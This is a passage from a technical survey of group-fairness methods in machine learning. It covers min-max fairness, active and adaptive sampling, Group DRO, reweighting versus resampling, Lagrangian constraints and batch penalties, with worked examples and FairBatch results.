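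With three groups, minimising the gap and minimising the worst error can favour different models, even when both models are efficient. Suppose one model has error rates of 5%, 18% and 20%, and another has 12%, 13% and 22%. The second has the smaller gap between its best and worst groups, at 10 points instead of 15, but the first has the lower worst error, at 20% instead of 22%.

Min-max fairness alone doesn't rule out pointless harm. If a developer added random errors to the men's predictions until their loss rose from 1.50 to 2.00, the highest loss would still be 2.00, so the objective would not penalise the change. Martinez and colleagues therefore also require the model to be Pareto-efficient. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) observes that earlier work on min-max error mostly left open how to choose among tied solutions. A lexicographic rule would go on to minimise the second-worst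 group's loss, then the third-worst, and so on.

Raising the worst group's accuracy lowers the largest possible gap between groups. As Li, Yao and colleagues point out in *Alpha and Prejudice*, no group can be more than 100% accurate, so if worst-group accuracy is 80%, no two groups can differ by more than 20 percentage points. A 20-point limit is loose, and the limit becomes useful only when the worst group is doing well.

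### One example at a time

Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, turn the aim into a very short program. They object to equalising methods because these can level down, and a worse prediction may cost someone access to a service. At each step, their program:

1. measures every group's average loss on a comparison set, a fixed sample that includes all the groups;
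2. picks the group with the highest loss;
3. draws a fresh example from that group; and
4. takes one gradient step on that example.

At the end, it returns the average of the weights from all the steps.

The program draws a mix of women and men if we lower the women's variance in the crude model from 2 to 0.7. We assume that each step moves $w$ a tenth of the way towards the drawn value and, for simplicity, that every draw equals its group's average. At $w=0.5$, the women's loss is 0.95 and the men's is 0.75, so the program draws a woman. After three such draws $w$ is about 0.64 and the men's loss is higher, so the program draws a man. From then on $w$ bounces between roughly 0.54 and 0.64, and about three in five draws are women, a share that nobody had to choose in advance. The average of $w$ settles at 0.6, where both losses are 0.86.

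Their main theorem limits how far the result can be from the best possible. Write $L_i$ for the true average loss of group $i$ and $\bar w_T$ for the averaged weights after $T$ steps. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i L_i(\bar w_T)\right]\le \min_w\max_i L_i(w)+\frac{DG}{\sqrt T}+2R,$$

where $D$ is the greatest distance the weights can be from their starting point, $G$ is the steepest slope of any group's loss, and $R$ bounds the error in measuring group losses on the comparison set.

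The middle term is the optimisation error, and halving it takes four times as many steps. The last term depends on the size of the smallest group, because $R$ falls as one over the square root of that size, apart from a logarithmic factor. With 100 women and 10,000 men in the comparison set, neither another million men nor more training would reduce $R$. Halving it would take about 400 women in total.

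Leaving measurement error aside, the proof is one chain of comparisons. Let $i_t$ be the group drawn at step $t$ and $w^\star$ the min-max model. On average over the draws,

$$\frac1T\sum_t\max_i L_i(w_t)=\frac1T\sum_t L_{i_t}(w_t)\le\frac1T\sum_t L_{i_t}(w^\star)+\frac{DG}{\sqrt T}\le\max_i L_i(w^\star)+\frac{DG}{\sqrt T}.$$

The equality holds because the program always draws from the worst group. The next inequality follows from a standard result that gradient descent on a sequence of convex losses has an average loss at most $DG/\sqrt T$ above that of any fixed model. The last inequality holds because $w^\star$'s average loss on the drawn groups cannot exceed its loss on its worst group.

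The theorem assumes fresh examples, but most developers have a fixed dataset. If the program redraws examples from the training data, Abernethy and colleagues still prove the $1/\sqrt T$ rate, but only for the worst group's training loss.

They also give a faster method that reweights groups instead of sampling from them. It keeps a weight for every group, raises the weights of groups with high losses, and takes gradient steps on the weighted loss. After $T$ steps, its optimisation error is at most $2DG\sqrt{\ln g}/T$ for $g$ groups. With two groups, the bounds guarantee an error of at most 1% of $DG$ after 10,000 steps of the sampling method or 167 steps of the faster one. However, each step of the faster method needs a gradient over the full dataset, and the guarantee covers only training loss.

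Both results assume a convex loss, so, like FairBatch's guarantee, they don't cover networks with hidden layers. Theory for the non-convex case is still at an early stage. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) proves a worst-group guarantee, but only for a single neuron. The averaging also differs from practice, where developers usually keep the final weights. In the crude example, the final $w$ could be anywhere between 0.54 and 0.64.

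### When one group never stops being worst

With the women's variance back at 2, women have the higher loss at every mix, so the sampler draws only women. Abernethy and colleagues accept this as a reasonable criticism and offer a compromise. Before running the method, the developer replaces each group's data with a blend,

$$\tilde D_i=(1-p)D_i+pD_{\text{all}},$$

where $D_{\text{all}}$ is the whole population and $p$ is a number between 0 and 1. If women are half the population and $p=0.5$, a draw from the women's blend is a woman three times out of four. The crude model then settles at $w=0.75$. Compared with drawing only women, the women's loss rises from 2.00 to 2.06 and the men's falls from 1.50 to 1.06. That looks like a good bargain, but the method has no rule for choosing $p$. The developer has to decide how much of the worst group's accuracy to give up.

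Another response is to subtract the loss that each group would have under its own best model, and to minimise the largest remainder, called regret. In the crude example this removes the noise and gives $w=0.5$. But Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, show that minimising regret can also serve a group badly. They predicted the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from age alone. The possible improvement over predicting an average income for everyone was about ten times as large for non-white workers as for white workers. Minimising the largest regret achieved 82% of the possible improvement for non-white workers, but gave white workers worse predictions than the simple average did, with a score of −74%.

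Han and colleagues propose to compare groups by the share of their possible improvement that a model achieves:

$$s_g=\frac{L_g^{\text{base}}-L_g}{L_g^{\text{base}}-L_g^{\text{best}}},$$

where $L_g$ is the group's average loss under the model, $L_g^{\text{base}}$ is its loss under the simple baseline and $L_g^{\text{best}}$ is its loss under the best model for that group. Maximising the smallest $s_g$ gave both groups 57%. The price is an extra estimate: the developer has to know how well each group could do with a model of its own, which is hardest to establish for a small group.

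### Choosing whose data to collect next

Shekhar, Fields and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification*, choose between groups earlier, during data collection. A developer can collect only a limited number of labelled examples and must decide, one at a time, which group each should come from.

Sampling equal numbers from each group can be the wrong choice. In one example, every person has two measurements and a label, and the two labels are equally common. In group $u$, the measurements cluster around $(-2,2)$ for one label and $(2,-2)$ for the other. In group $v$, the centres are $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,1)$. All the clusters have the same spread, so group $u$ is easier to classify because its centres are twice as far apart.

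The classifier must use one straight line for both groups, and the best lines for the two groups are perpendicular. The normal distribution gives the accuracies:

| Line | Accuracy for $u$ | Accuracy for $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Best for $u$ | 99.8% | 50% |
| Best for $v$ | 50% | 92.1% |
| Best for the worse-off group | 89.7% | 89.7% |

Shekhar and colleagues trained a logistic regression at 1,001 mixes of the two groups and found that worst-group accuracy peaked when group $u$ supplied about 23% of the examples. With equal shares, the line tilts too far towards $u$, the easier group. When they moved the centres so that $v$ became the easier group, $u$ needed the larger share. A developer who doesn't know beforehand which group is harder has to find the best mix while collecting data.

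In each round, their algorithm takes two examples from the chosen group. It adds one to the training set and keeps the other in a separate set for estimating that group's loss, so that the estimate does not come from data the classifier has fitted. After retraining, it chooses the next group by its upper confidence bound, which is the highest loss the group could plausibly have given the evidence so far. In the practical version, this is roughly

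$$U_z=\hat L_z+\frac{c_0}{\sqrt{N_z}},$$

where $\hat L_z$ is the measured loss, $N_z$ is the number of examples from group $z$, and $c_0$ sets how much uncertainty counts. Take $c_0=0.5$. A group with a measured loss of 0.20 from 400 examples scores 0.225, and a group with a loss of 0.17 from only 25 examples scores 0.27. The algorithm samples from the group with 25 examples, although its measured loss is lower. (The version with the proof adds a third term, because the classifier trained on the current data may differ from the best one for the current mix.)

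The algorithm also forces exploration: if any group has fewer than $t^\xi$ examples at round $t$, for a chosen $\xi$ between 0 and 1, it samples from the group with the fewest. At $\xi=0.5$, every group has about 100 examples or more after 10,000 rounds. Without exploration, a few lucky early examples can make a hard group look easy, and the algorithm may then sample that group too rarely to correct the estimate. In the paper's simulations, a purely greedy version often got stuck at the wrong mix of groups. Abernethy and colleagues' sampler is also greedy, but its comparison set contains examples from every group from the start, so its estimates do not depend on which groups it has sampled.

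For many common kinds of classifier, Shekhar and colleagues prove that the worst group's excess loss falls roughly as $1/\sqrt n$ with the number of examples $n$, and that no algorithm can improve on that rate in general. The constant in their bound grows as the smallest share in the fair mix shrinks, so the guarantee is weak when one group needs very few examples.

### When the best mix equalises the losses

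Shekhar and colleagues' proof rests on two assumptions under which a single best mix exists and gives every group the same loss:

- Each group's loss changes continuously with the mix, and a larger share for a group always lowers that group's loss.
- The best classifier for any one group has a lower loss on that group than on any other.

Suppose there are two groups, $u$ and $v$. Group $v$ has the higher loss when all the examples come from $u$, and $u$ has the higher loss when they all come from $v$. As the mix shifts between these extremes, the difference between their losses changes continuously and in one direction, so it is zero at exactly one point. Moving away from that point in either direction raises one group's loss.

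The example with two measurements satisfies both conditions. The crude model satisfies them when the women's variance is 0.7 but not when it is 2. At a variance of 2, even the best prediction for women, $w=1$, has a higher loss for women than for men, so the losses never cross and the min-max mix contains no men.

The same thing can happen with real data. In a census dataset often used to test income prediction, white men were the group with the lowest accuracy, and more examples of white men barely helped. A sampler that always picks the group with the highest loss keeps collecting them. Shekhar and colleagues therefore add a term to $U_z$ that rewards groups whose accuracy has risen over recent rounds. On synthetic data where one group could only reach a low accuracy, this term left worst-group accuracy about the same and raised the other group's accuracy by four points.

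Li and colleagues make a related point about single examples. Training follows gradients, and they construct two examples with nearly the same gradient, although one has three times the loss of the other. A high loss means that predictions are poor, but not necessarily that more training will improve them.

*Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) compares the number of examples that different methods need to get within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible worst-group error. For $k$ groups and a class of models with complexity $d$, choosing groups adaptively takes on the order of $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ examples, while the best known methods that fix the number of examples from each group in advance take on the order of $dk/\varepsilon^2$. With $d=1{,}000$ and $k=10$, adaptive selection needs about a tenth as many examples, ignoring constants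 and logarithms, because it doesn't have to learn the whole task separately from every group.

Collecting one example at a time is slow, so Haghtalab and colleagues also ask how few rounds of collection are enough. If some model in the class makes no errors on any group, three rounds cut the factor $k$ to about $\sqrt k$. But this reduction requires collecting new data. *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes* (2023) notes that a sample size of $dk/\varepsilon^2$ is unavoidable when the dataset is assembled beforehand. This limit applies to FairBatch and other methods that redraw from a fixed dataset.

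### Group DRO: weights instead of draws

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), the method that Sagawa and colleagues tested on the hair-colour photographs, pursues the same aim with weights. It solves

$$\min_w\ \max_{q}\ \sum_g q_g L_g(w),$$

where the weights $q_g$ are non-negative and add up to 1. For any fixed model, the sum is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss, so this is min-max fairness in another form. One can read it as a game in which one player adjusts the model to lower the weighted loss and the other adjusts the weights to raise it.

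The weights change by an exponential rule:

$$q_g^{(t)}=\frac{q_g^{(t-1)}\exp(\eta_q L_g)}{\sum_{h}q_h^{(t-1)}\exp(\eta_q L_h)}.$$

The program then takes a gradient step on the loss with the new weights. In practice, it estimates $L_g$ from the examples it has just drawn. Suppose women and men start with equal weights, their losses are 0.95 and 0.75, and $\eta_q=1$. After one update, the weights are 0.55 and 0.45. If the losses stayed the same, another update would change the weights to 0.60 and 0.40.

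Because each update multiplies the previous weight, $q_g$ reflects all the losses a group has had so far. When women's loss falls below men's, the weight on women begins to shrink but does not immediately return to one half. Abernethy and colleagues' sampler uses only the current losses, so it switches groups at once. If women's loss stays higher permanently, the weight on women approaches 1, and Group DRO concentrates on them just as the sampler does.

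An earlier version of Group DRO picked the group with the worst average loss at every step. Sagawa and colleagues found this unstable in some settings, so they adopted the gradual weights. For convex losses, they prove that the error falls as $1/\sqrt T$, the same rate as for Abernethy and colleagues' sampler. An epoch takes less than 5% longer than in ordinary training. The rule is not enough on its own for large networks, because a network that fits every training example has no high-loss group.

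### Recent uses in language and speech models

Developers often fine-tune language models on pairs of responses, training the model to favour the response that people preferred. If groups of people have different preferences, the average can follow the majority. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply Group DRO's weights to this kind of training. Their program draws groups in proportion to their size, so it corrects for how seldom it sees a small one. When it draws an example with loss $\ell$ from group $g$, it updates

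$$q_g\leftarrow q_g\exp\!\left(\eta_q\,\frac{N}{N_g}\,\ell\right)$$

and rescales the weights to add up to 1, where $N_g$ is the group's size and $N$ the total. They used opinion surveys from five countries, with 309 items for China and 712 for Japan out of 2,539. Under this rule, a loss on a Chinese item would count about 8.2 times and a loss on a Japanese item about 3.6 times.

In that test, on the small language model Gemma-2B, the weighted method improved results for the worst-off country. Ramesh and colleagues say it offers no significant advantage when groups are balanced and equally difficult. Their convergence proof covers fine-tuning only the model's final layer, where the loss is convex, and not the whole network. *TPO* (2026) guards preference training against changes in the group weights, and also against errors in the preference labels and shifts in the prompts.

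The groups need not consist of people. *CTC-DRO* (2025) adapts Group DRO to narrow the differences between languages in speech recognition. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026), Panaganti, Liang and colleagues sort mathematics problems by how often the model currently solves them, and give more weight to the harder groups. Problems move between groups as the model improves. The program scores each group by its mean loss, because a total would favour the most common group. The method raised the proportion of problems solved within eight attempts by 9% to 13% in relative terms, depending on model size, compared with treating all problems alike. Panaganti and colleagues call one component a sampler, but they implement it by reweighting the updates, without changing how problems are drawn.

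## How sampling compares with reweighting and fairness constraints in theory

Drawing an example more often has, on average, the same effect on a network as multiplying that example's loss, so Panaganti and colleagues could implement their sampler as a set of weights. A fairness constraint can also take the form of example weights. The three approaches differ in how noisy they make training and in how much they can change a model.

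### The same gradient on average

If a program draws example $i$ with probability $p_i$, the expected gradient is $\sum_i p_i\nabla\ell_i$. If it draws all $n$ examples with equal probability and multiplies each loss by $np_i$, the expected gradient is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (np_i)\,\nabla\ell_i=\sum_{i=1}^n p_i\,\nabla\ell_i,$$

which is the same thing.

In the running example, FairBatch's first update raised the positive women's share of the batch from 0.10 to 0.11. Each of the 100 positive women then fills a given place in the batch with probability 0.0011, which multiplied by 1,000 gives a weight of 1.1. The 300 positive men share 0.29, so each has a weight of 0.967, and people with a negative label keep a weight of 1. Sampling uniformly and applying these weights to the loss would minimise the same objective.

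### Why training can still go differently

An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, compare the noise in the two methods. Their model has two groups, everyone in a group has the same loss, and the program takes one example per step. Group $g$ supplies a share $f_g$ of the data but should have a share $a_g$ of the objective, so reweighting multiplies its losses by $a_g/f_g$. For a network with one weight, the variances of the gradient are

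$$\text{sampling: } a_1g_1^2+a_2g_2^2-\bar g^2,\qquad \text{weighting: } \frac{a_1^2}{f_1}g_1^2+\frac{a_2^2}{f_2}g_2^2-\bar g^2,$$

where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the groups' gradients and $\bar g=a_1g_1+a_2g_2$.

The same calculation works for the three cells in the running example. If their gradients are equally large, the average squared gradient under weighting is $\sum_g a_g^2/f_g$ times its value under sampling.

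| Positive women's share of the objective | Weight of each positive woman | Average squared gradient, weighting relative to sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 1.1 | 1.001 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 1.13 |
| 0.40 | 4 | 2.20 |

Sampling and weighting differ little after a single FairBatch update, but the difference grows with the size of the correction. Weighting can even produce less noisy gradients than sampling if most of the gradient comes from a group whose weight is below 1.

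An and colleagues show how the extra noise can ruin a training run, using a network with one parameter, $\theta$. Group 1's loss is U-shaped, with its minimum at $\theta=-1$, and flat for positive $\theta$. Group 2's loss has its minimum at $\theta=1$ and is flat for negative $\theta$. Group 2 should make up 60% of the objective, so $\theta=1$ is the better solution. Because Group 2 supplies only 10% of the data, each of its examples has a weight of 6.

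With reweighting and a step size of 0.5, a step on a group 2 example moves $\theta$ by three times its distance from 1, leaving it twice as far away on the other side. Starting from 1.1, successive draws from group 2 take $\theta$ to 0.8, 1.4, 0.2, 2.6 and −2.2. Draws from group 1 leave $\theta$ unchanged until it is negative, then move it toward −1, where group 2's loss is flat and so cannot bring it back. With sampling, 60% of draws come from group 2, and each of those halves the distance to 1.

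In this example, the condition for stability near $\theta=1$ is a step size of at most 2 for sampling and at most $2f_2/a_2\approx0.33$ for weighting. An and colleagues address the option of using a smaller step with a second example, in which the losses are V-shaped. Under weighting, the variance of the gradient is about 3.24 near the better solution and 0.018 near the worse one, while under sampling it is 0.24 near both. Over a long run, noise is therefore more likely to move the weighted run out of the better solution than out of the worse one. In a simulation with a step size of 0.12, the weighted run started near $\theta=1$ and ended at −1, while the sampled run stayed near 1.

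Most of these proofs concern a model with a single parameter, and they rely on each group having its own separate valley in the loss. They also assume that the only randomness is which group is drawn next. Filling every batch with a fixed number of examples per group, as Inria's code does, would remove that randomness, and this could be combined with reweighting.

Variation within groups would remain. At a share of 0.20, sampling puts 40 positive women in a batch of 200, while weighting puts in 20 and counts each twice, so weighting estimates the women's gradient from half as many examples. Over an epoch of five batches, however, sampling draws the same 100 women twice each and leaves out 100 of the 300 positive men, while weighting uses everyone once.

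An and colleagues also trained small neural networks on real data. One task was to predict which bank customers would take out a deposit, as about 11% did. The average score for ranking these customers above the others, where 1 is perfect, was 0.952 with sampling, 0.931 with weighting and 0.928 with neither. In predicting house prices, sampling had a mean squared error 12% below that of the best weighted version. These results support the theory, but the researchers balanced labels and price ranges, not demographic groups, and did not measure a group gap.

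### Weights fixed before training

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, set the weights once, from counts. An example with sensitive attribute $s$ and label $c$ gets the weight

$$W(s,c)=\frac{N_s\,N_c}{N\,N_{s,c}},$$

where $N$ is the number of examples and the subscripts restrict the count to a group, a label or both. This is the number of such people there would be if label and group were unrelated, divided by the number there actually are. In the running example:

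| | People | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive women | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Negative women | 400 | 0.75 | 300 |
| Positive men | 300 | 0.667 | 200 |
| Negative men | 200 | 1.5 | 300 |

After weighting, the base rate is 40% for both women and men. Kamiran and Calders aim for demographic parity and measure discrimination as the difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions. One of their motivating cases is a set of hiring records in which past decisions favoured white men. For learning algorithms that cannot use weights, they resample each cell to its weighted count.

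Equal base rates in the training data do not guarantee equal rates of positive predictions. If the network can classify everyone correctly, its weighted error is zero whatever the weights are, and the 40-point gap remains. In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018), Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues tested fixed reweighing on four datasets and found that it often left "substantial disparity" in demographic parity.

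An equalised-odds method could also produce these weights, because they keep the total for each label unchanged, at 400 positives and 600 negatives, and only shift weight between women and men within each label. FairBatch's equalised-odds version would have the same objective if its two parameters reached 0.30 for negative women and 0.20 for positive women. If a gap remained at that point, FairBatch would continue to adjust its parameters, while the reweighing weights would stay fixed.

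### Weights that respond to the model

*AdaFair* (Iosifidis and Ntoutsi, 2019) adapts boosting, which trains a series of simple models and combines their votes. Ordinary boosting gives more weight to examples that the latest model got wrong. AdaFair multiplies that weight by a further $1+u$ if the person belongs to the group with more errors of that kind, where $u$ is the gap between the groups' error rates for all the models combined so far. If the combined model missed 30% of women with positive labels and 10% of men with positive labels, each positive woman whom the latest model missed would get an extra factor of 1.2. Positive women whom the latest model classified correctly would not get the extra factor, whereas FairBatch raises the chance of drawing every positive woman. The original method targets equalised odds, and *Parity-based Cumulative Fairness-aware Boosting* (2022) adds versions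 for demographic parity and equal opportunity.

Chai and Wang (2022), in *Fairness with Adaptive Weights*, give every group the same total weight and divide it among the group's members according to their current losses:

$$w_i=\max\!\left(\frac{\ell_i-\mu}{2\alpha},\,0\right),$$

where $\mu$ is whatever number makes the weights add up to the required total. Suppose three people have losses of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and share a total weight of 3. With $\alpha=0.1$, their weights are 2.5, 0.5 and 0. With $\alpha=0.4$, they are 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5. The program retrains the model with the new weights and repeats until they settle.

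This method never measures a gap, and a group on which the model does badly gets no more total weight than any other. Chai and Wang prove that the weighted loss, times a constant, is an upper limit on the gaps in equal opportunity and equalised odds. The gaps must therefore be small if the loss is close to zero, but a model with a substantial loss could still have a large gap.

The weights change most often in Yan, Seto and Apostoloff (2022), *FORML*. For every batch, the program takes a trial step with the current weights and computes a fairness loss on a separate set of examples. It then adjusts the weights to lower that fairness loss and takes the real step. Leaving aside a normalisation, the slope of the fairness loss $L_f$ with respect to the weight of example $i$ is

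$$\frac{\partial L_f}{\partial w_i}=-\eta\,\nabla L_f(\tilde\theta)^\top\nabla\ell_i(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ and $\tilde\theta$ are the network's weights before and after the trial step and $\eta$ is the step size. An example therefore gains weight if learning from it would also improve fairness, whichever group it belongs to. This costs two extra gradient updates per batch. When Yan and colleagues predicted whether annotators had labelled celebrities attractive, the gender gap in the share of positives found fell from 24.9 to 22.3 points. With five runs and standard errors of about 1.7 points on each figure, that could be chance.

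| Method | What determines the weights or shares | When they change |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reweighing | Counts of each group and label | Never |
| AdaFair | Errors on each example, and the gap of the combined model | After each boosting round |
| Adaptive weights | Each example's loss compared with others in its group | After each retraining |
| FORML | Fairness loss on a separate set | Every batch |
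| FairBatch | The largest gap between losses on the training data | After each epoch |

### Turning a constraint into costs

A fairness constraint specifies the desired result, which is the lowest error achievable with a gap no larger than $\varepsilon$. Such problems are usually solved with a Lagrange multiplier, a number $m\ge0$ that sets the penalty for breaking the constraint. Agarwal and colleagues use multipliers to turn the problem into ordinary training with a penalty for each prediction. Their method covers several fairness measures, and the running example illustrates it with equal opportunity.

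1. **State the constraint.** The model finds 85% of all positives but only 70% of positive women. A suitable constraint is $T_{\text{all}}-T_{\text{women}}\le\varepsilon$, where $T$ is the share of positives found.

2. **Add it to the error with a multiplier.** The program now minimises

$$\text{error}+m\,(T_{\text{all}}-T_{\text{women}}-\varepsilon).$$

3. **Divide the total among individuals.** Take one error among the 1,000 people as the unit of cost. Finding one more positive person raises $T_{\text{all}}$ by 1/400, which adds $1000m/400=2.5m$ to the cost. If that person is a woman, $T_{\text{women}}$ also rises by 1/100, which subtracts $10m$. So a positive prediction costs $-7.5m$ for a positive woman and $2.5m$ for a positive man, and a negative prediction costs 1 for either, because it is an error.

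4. **Convert the costs to weights.** Only the difference between the two costs affects which prediction is better. Missing a positive woman is worse than finding her by $1+7.5m$, and for a positive man the difference is $1-2.5m$. Training with these costs is the same as training with these weights.

At $m=1/75$, the weights are 1.1 and 0.967, the same as after FairBatch's first update. Each further increase of $1/75$ in $m$ corresponds to another FairBatch step of 0.01.

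The multipliers also change in response to the measured gap. Agarwal and colleagues describe a game in which one player chooses the classifier with the lowest loss and the other raises the multipliers of violated constraints. The size of each increase depends on the size of the violation, whereas FairBatch's step is fixed. Unlike FairBatch, the game requires a fully trained classifier in every round. The final model keeps all of these classifiers and picks one at random for each prediction.

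The theory guarantees that this mixture's error is close to the lowest the constraints allow. But it assumes that training finds the classifier that minimizes its objective in every round, which no one can guarantee for a deep network. The worst-case bound is also loose. It depends on a limit $B$ on the multipliers and a tolerance $\nu$. With $B=10$, $\nu=0.1$, two groups and demographic parity, training could take nearly 260,000 rounds under the bound, and the gap between a group's rate and the overall rate could still exceed its limit by 12 percentage points, plus sampling error.

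### Where the likeness ends

In the equal-opportunity example, $m=0.4$ gives positive women a weight of 4 and positive men a weight of 0. This is the mix at FairBatch's upper limit, and no sampler can shift it further because a share cannot be negative.

A multiplier can make an example's weight negative. At $m=0.5$, the weight for positive men is $-0.25$, so a correct prediction for a positive man has a higher weighted loss than a wrong one. Agarwal and colleagues handle this by training on these men as if they were negative, with a weight of 0.25. A strict enough constraint can therefore teach a model to reject qualified men, which is levelling down. Sampling can also make predictions worse for men, by selecting them less often, but every example it uses keeps its original label.

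For demographic parity, the cost attaches to positive predictions regardless of the true label. If the multiplier $m$ applies to the difference between the overall rate of positive predictions and the women's rate, each positive prediction becomes cheaper by $m$ for a woman and dearer by $m$ for a man. The costs in the running example are then:

| | Cost of predicting negative | Cost of predicting positive | Equivalent weight if $m<1$ |
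|---|---|---|---|
| Positive woman | 1 | $-m$ | $1+m$ |
| Negative woman | 0 | $1-m$ | $1-m$ |
| Positive man | 1 | $m$ | $1-m$ |
| Negative man | 0 | $1+m$ | $1+m$ |

While $m$ is below 1, this is only reweighting, and a network that can classify everyone correctly will still do so. At $m=1$, marking a negative woman as positive or a positive man as negative adds no loss, and a mixture of classifiers can reach demographic parity by making such errors. Above 1, the labels of these two cells flip. With sampling, a perfect classifier stays optimal as long as all four cells remain in the batches. A constraint can therefore enforce demographic parity in cases where sampling cannot, by accepting wrong predictions.

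### Penalties inside a batch

Networks usually get a softer version of a constraint, in the form of a penalty added to the loss. Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2023), in *FAIRRET*, collect many such penalties in one framework. One kind compares each group's rate with the overall rate:

$$v_k=\left|\frac{\gamma_k}{\bar\gamma}-1\right|.$$

For equal opportunity in the running example, $v$ is 0.18 for women ($|0.70/0.85 - 1|$) and 0.06 for men ($|0.90/0.85 - 1|$). Because $v$ uses a ratio, a network cannot reduce the penalty by finding fewer positives in both groups by the same proportion. Penalties of this kind use predicted probabilities because training needs a gradient, which yes-or-no decisions do not provide, so they only approximate the gap in the decisions.

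If the program computes the penalty from a single batch, the measured rates for small groups are unreliable. The table gives the typical random error in the measured gap in miss rates when the true miss rates are 30% for women and 10% for men.

| Batch size | Positive women in the batch, on average | Typical error in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3 | 27 points |
| 200 | 20 | 11 points |
| 1,024 | 102 | 5 points |

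With a batch of 32, the error is larger than the 20-point gap, and about one batch in thirty contains no women with positive labels.

These errors do not average out as they do in ordinary training, because noise inflates the average absolute difference when the true difference is near zero. If a model missed 15% of each group, batches of 200 would still show an average gap of about 7 points. The penalty would keep adjusting the network, sometimes in the women's favour and sometimes in the men's, even though the true gap was zero.

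The choice of fairness measure affects how many examples the program can use. In *FairNVT*, Tang, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compute a demographic parity penalty in each batch and avoid equalised odds because they consider it potentially less stable to optimise. In a batch of 200 from the running example, demographic parity uses all 100 women, while equal opportunity uses only the 20 with a positive label.

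Even an exact constraint on every batch can miss a gap in the data as a whole. Suppose one batch has 60 women and 40 men, and the model marks 90% of each as positive. The next has 40 women and 60 men, and it marks 10% of each. Both batches satisfy demographic parity, but overall the model has marked 58% of women and 42% of men as positive. Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026), in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, prove that if the gap in every batch is at most $\varepsilon$, the overall gap is at most

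$$\varepsilon+\Delta_pR\left(\frac1{\bar p}+\frac1{1-\bar p}\right).$$

Here $\bar p$ is one group's overall share, $\Delta_p$ is the largest difference between that share and the group's share in any batch, and $R$ is the largest rate in any batch. If every batch has the same proportions of women and men, $\Delta_p$ is zero and the guarantee carries over in full.

Small batches can also make the constraint too strict. In a batch of one woman and one man, demographic parity would require the same prediction for both, whatever their qualifications. Troxell and colleagues therefore let individual batches violate the constraint and use a multiplier to keep the average violation within the limit over time. Their algorithm works on the predictions of an already trained network, so it does not solve the problem for training.

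FairBatch avoids most of the noise by measuring losses over the full training set before it changes the batch mix. Fursule, Kshirsagar and Avila (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Audio Deepfake Detection*, try something similar with a penalty in networks that distinguish real from synthetic speech. A batch of 24 contains only about six synthetic recordings per gender. They compare a penalty computed in each batch with one computed from predictions collected over a whole epoch. The table shows the gap between women and men in the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally common.

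| Network | No penalty | Penalty per batch | Penalty per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 3.55 points | 4.35 points | 2.52 points |
| Wav2Vec2 with ResNet18 | 1.47 points | 0.53 points | 1.41 points |

Fursule and colleagues conclude that collecting predictions over an epoch works better, but it did so in only one of their two networks. They also made the epoch-wide penalty five times as strong, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of less noise from that of a stronger penalty.

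## What the methods' own authors found in experiments

The proofs for FairBatch and the worst-group samplers do not cover deep networks as developers usually train them, so the case for using the methods with such networks rests on experiments. The methods' inventors ran most of the early experiments, mainly with simple models.

### FairBatch with logistic regression

Roh and colleagues ran their main tests on three datasets. COMPAS has 5,278 records for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, and AdultCensus has 43,131 for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Gender was the sensitive attribute in both. The third dataset was synthetic and had 3,000 examples. They kept a fifth of each real dataset and a third of the synthetic one for testing, and ran every experiment with ten random seeds.

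| Fairness measure | Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, FairBatch | Gap, ordinary training | Gap, FairBatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Synthetic | 88.5% | 85.5% | 11.5 | 1.2 |
| | COMPAS | 68.1% | 68.1% | 23.9 | 2.2 |
| | AdultCensus | 84.5% | 84.4% | 5.4 | 1.1 |
| Equalised odds | Synthetic | 88.5% | 85.6% | 11.5 | 3.8 |
| | COMPAS | 68.1% | 68.2% | 23.9 | 5.2 |
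| | AdultCensus | 84.5% | 84.3% | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| Demographic parity | Synthetic | 88.5% | 79.4% | 25.7 | 4.0 |
| | COMPAS | 68.1% | 68.1% | 19.2 | 3.6 |
| | AdultCensus | 84.5% | 82.3% | 12.5 | 1.0 |

The gaps between groups, measured in percentage points, shrank in all nine tests. On the real datasets, enforcing equal opportunity or equalised odds barely lowered accuracy. Enforcing demographic parity lowered it by 2.2 points on AdultCensus and 9.1 points on the synthetic data, which is unsurprising if base rates differ between groups. It did not lower accuracy on COMPAS, where the model is wrong about a third of the time and may be able to shift its errors between groups without making more of them.

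Roh and colleagues measured these gaps by taking each group's distance from the overall rate and reporting the larger one, rather than the difference between women and men. In the running example, the model finds 70% of positive women, 90% of positive men and 85% of positives overall, so they would report a gap of 15 points instead of 20. With two groups, their figure is always between half the difference and all of it. The 2.2 points on COMPAS could therefore be a difference of as much as 4.4 points between women and men.

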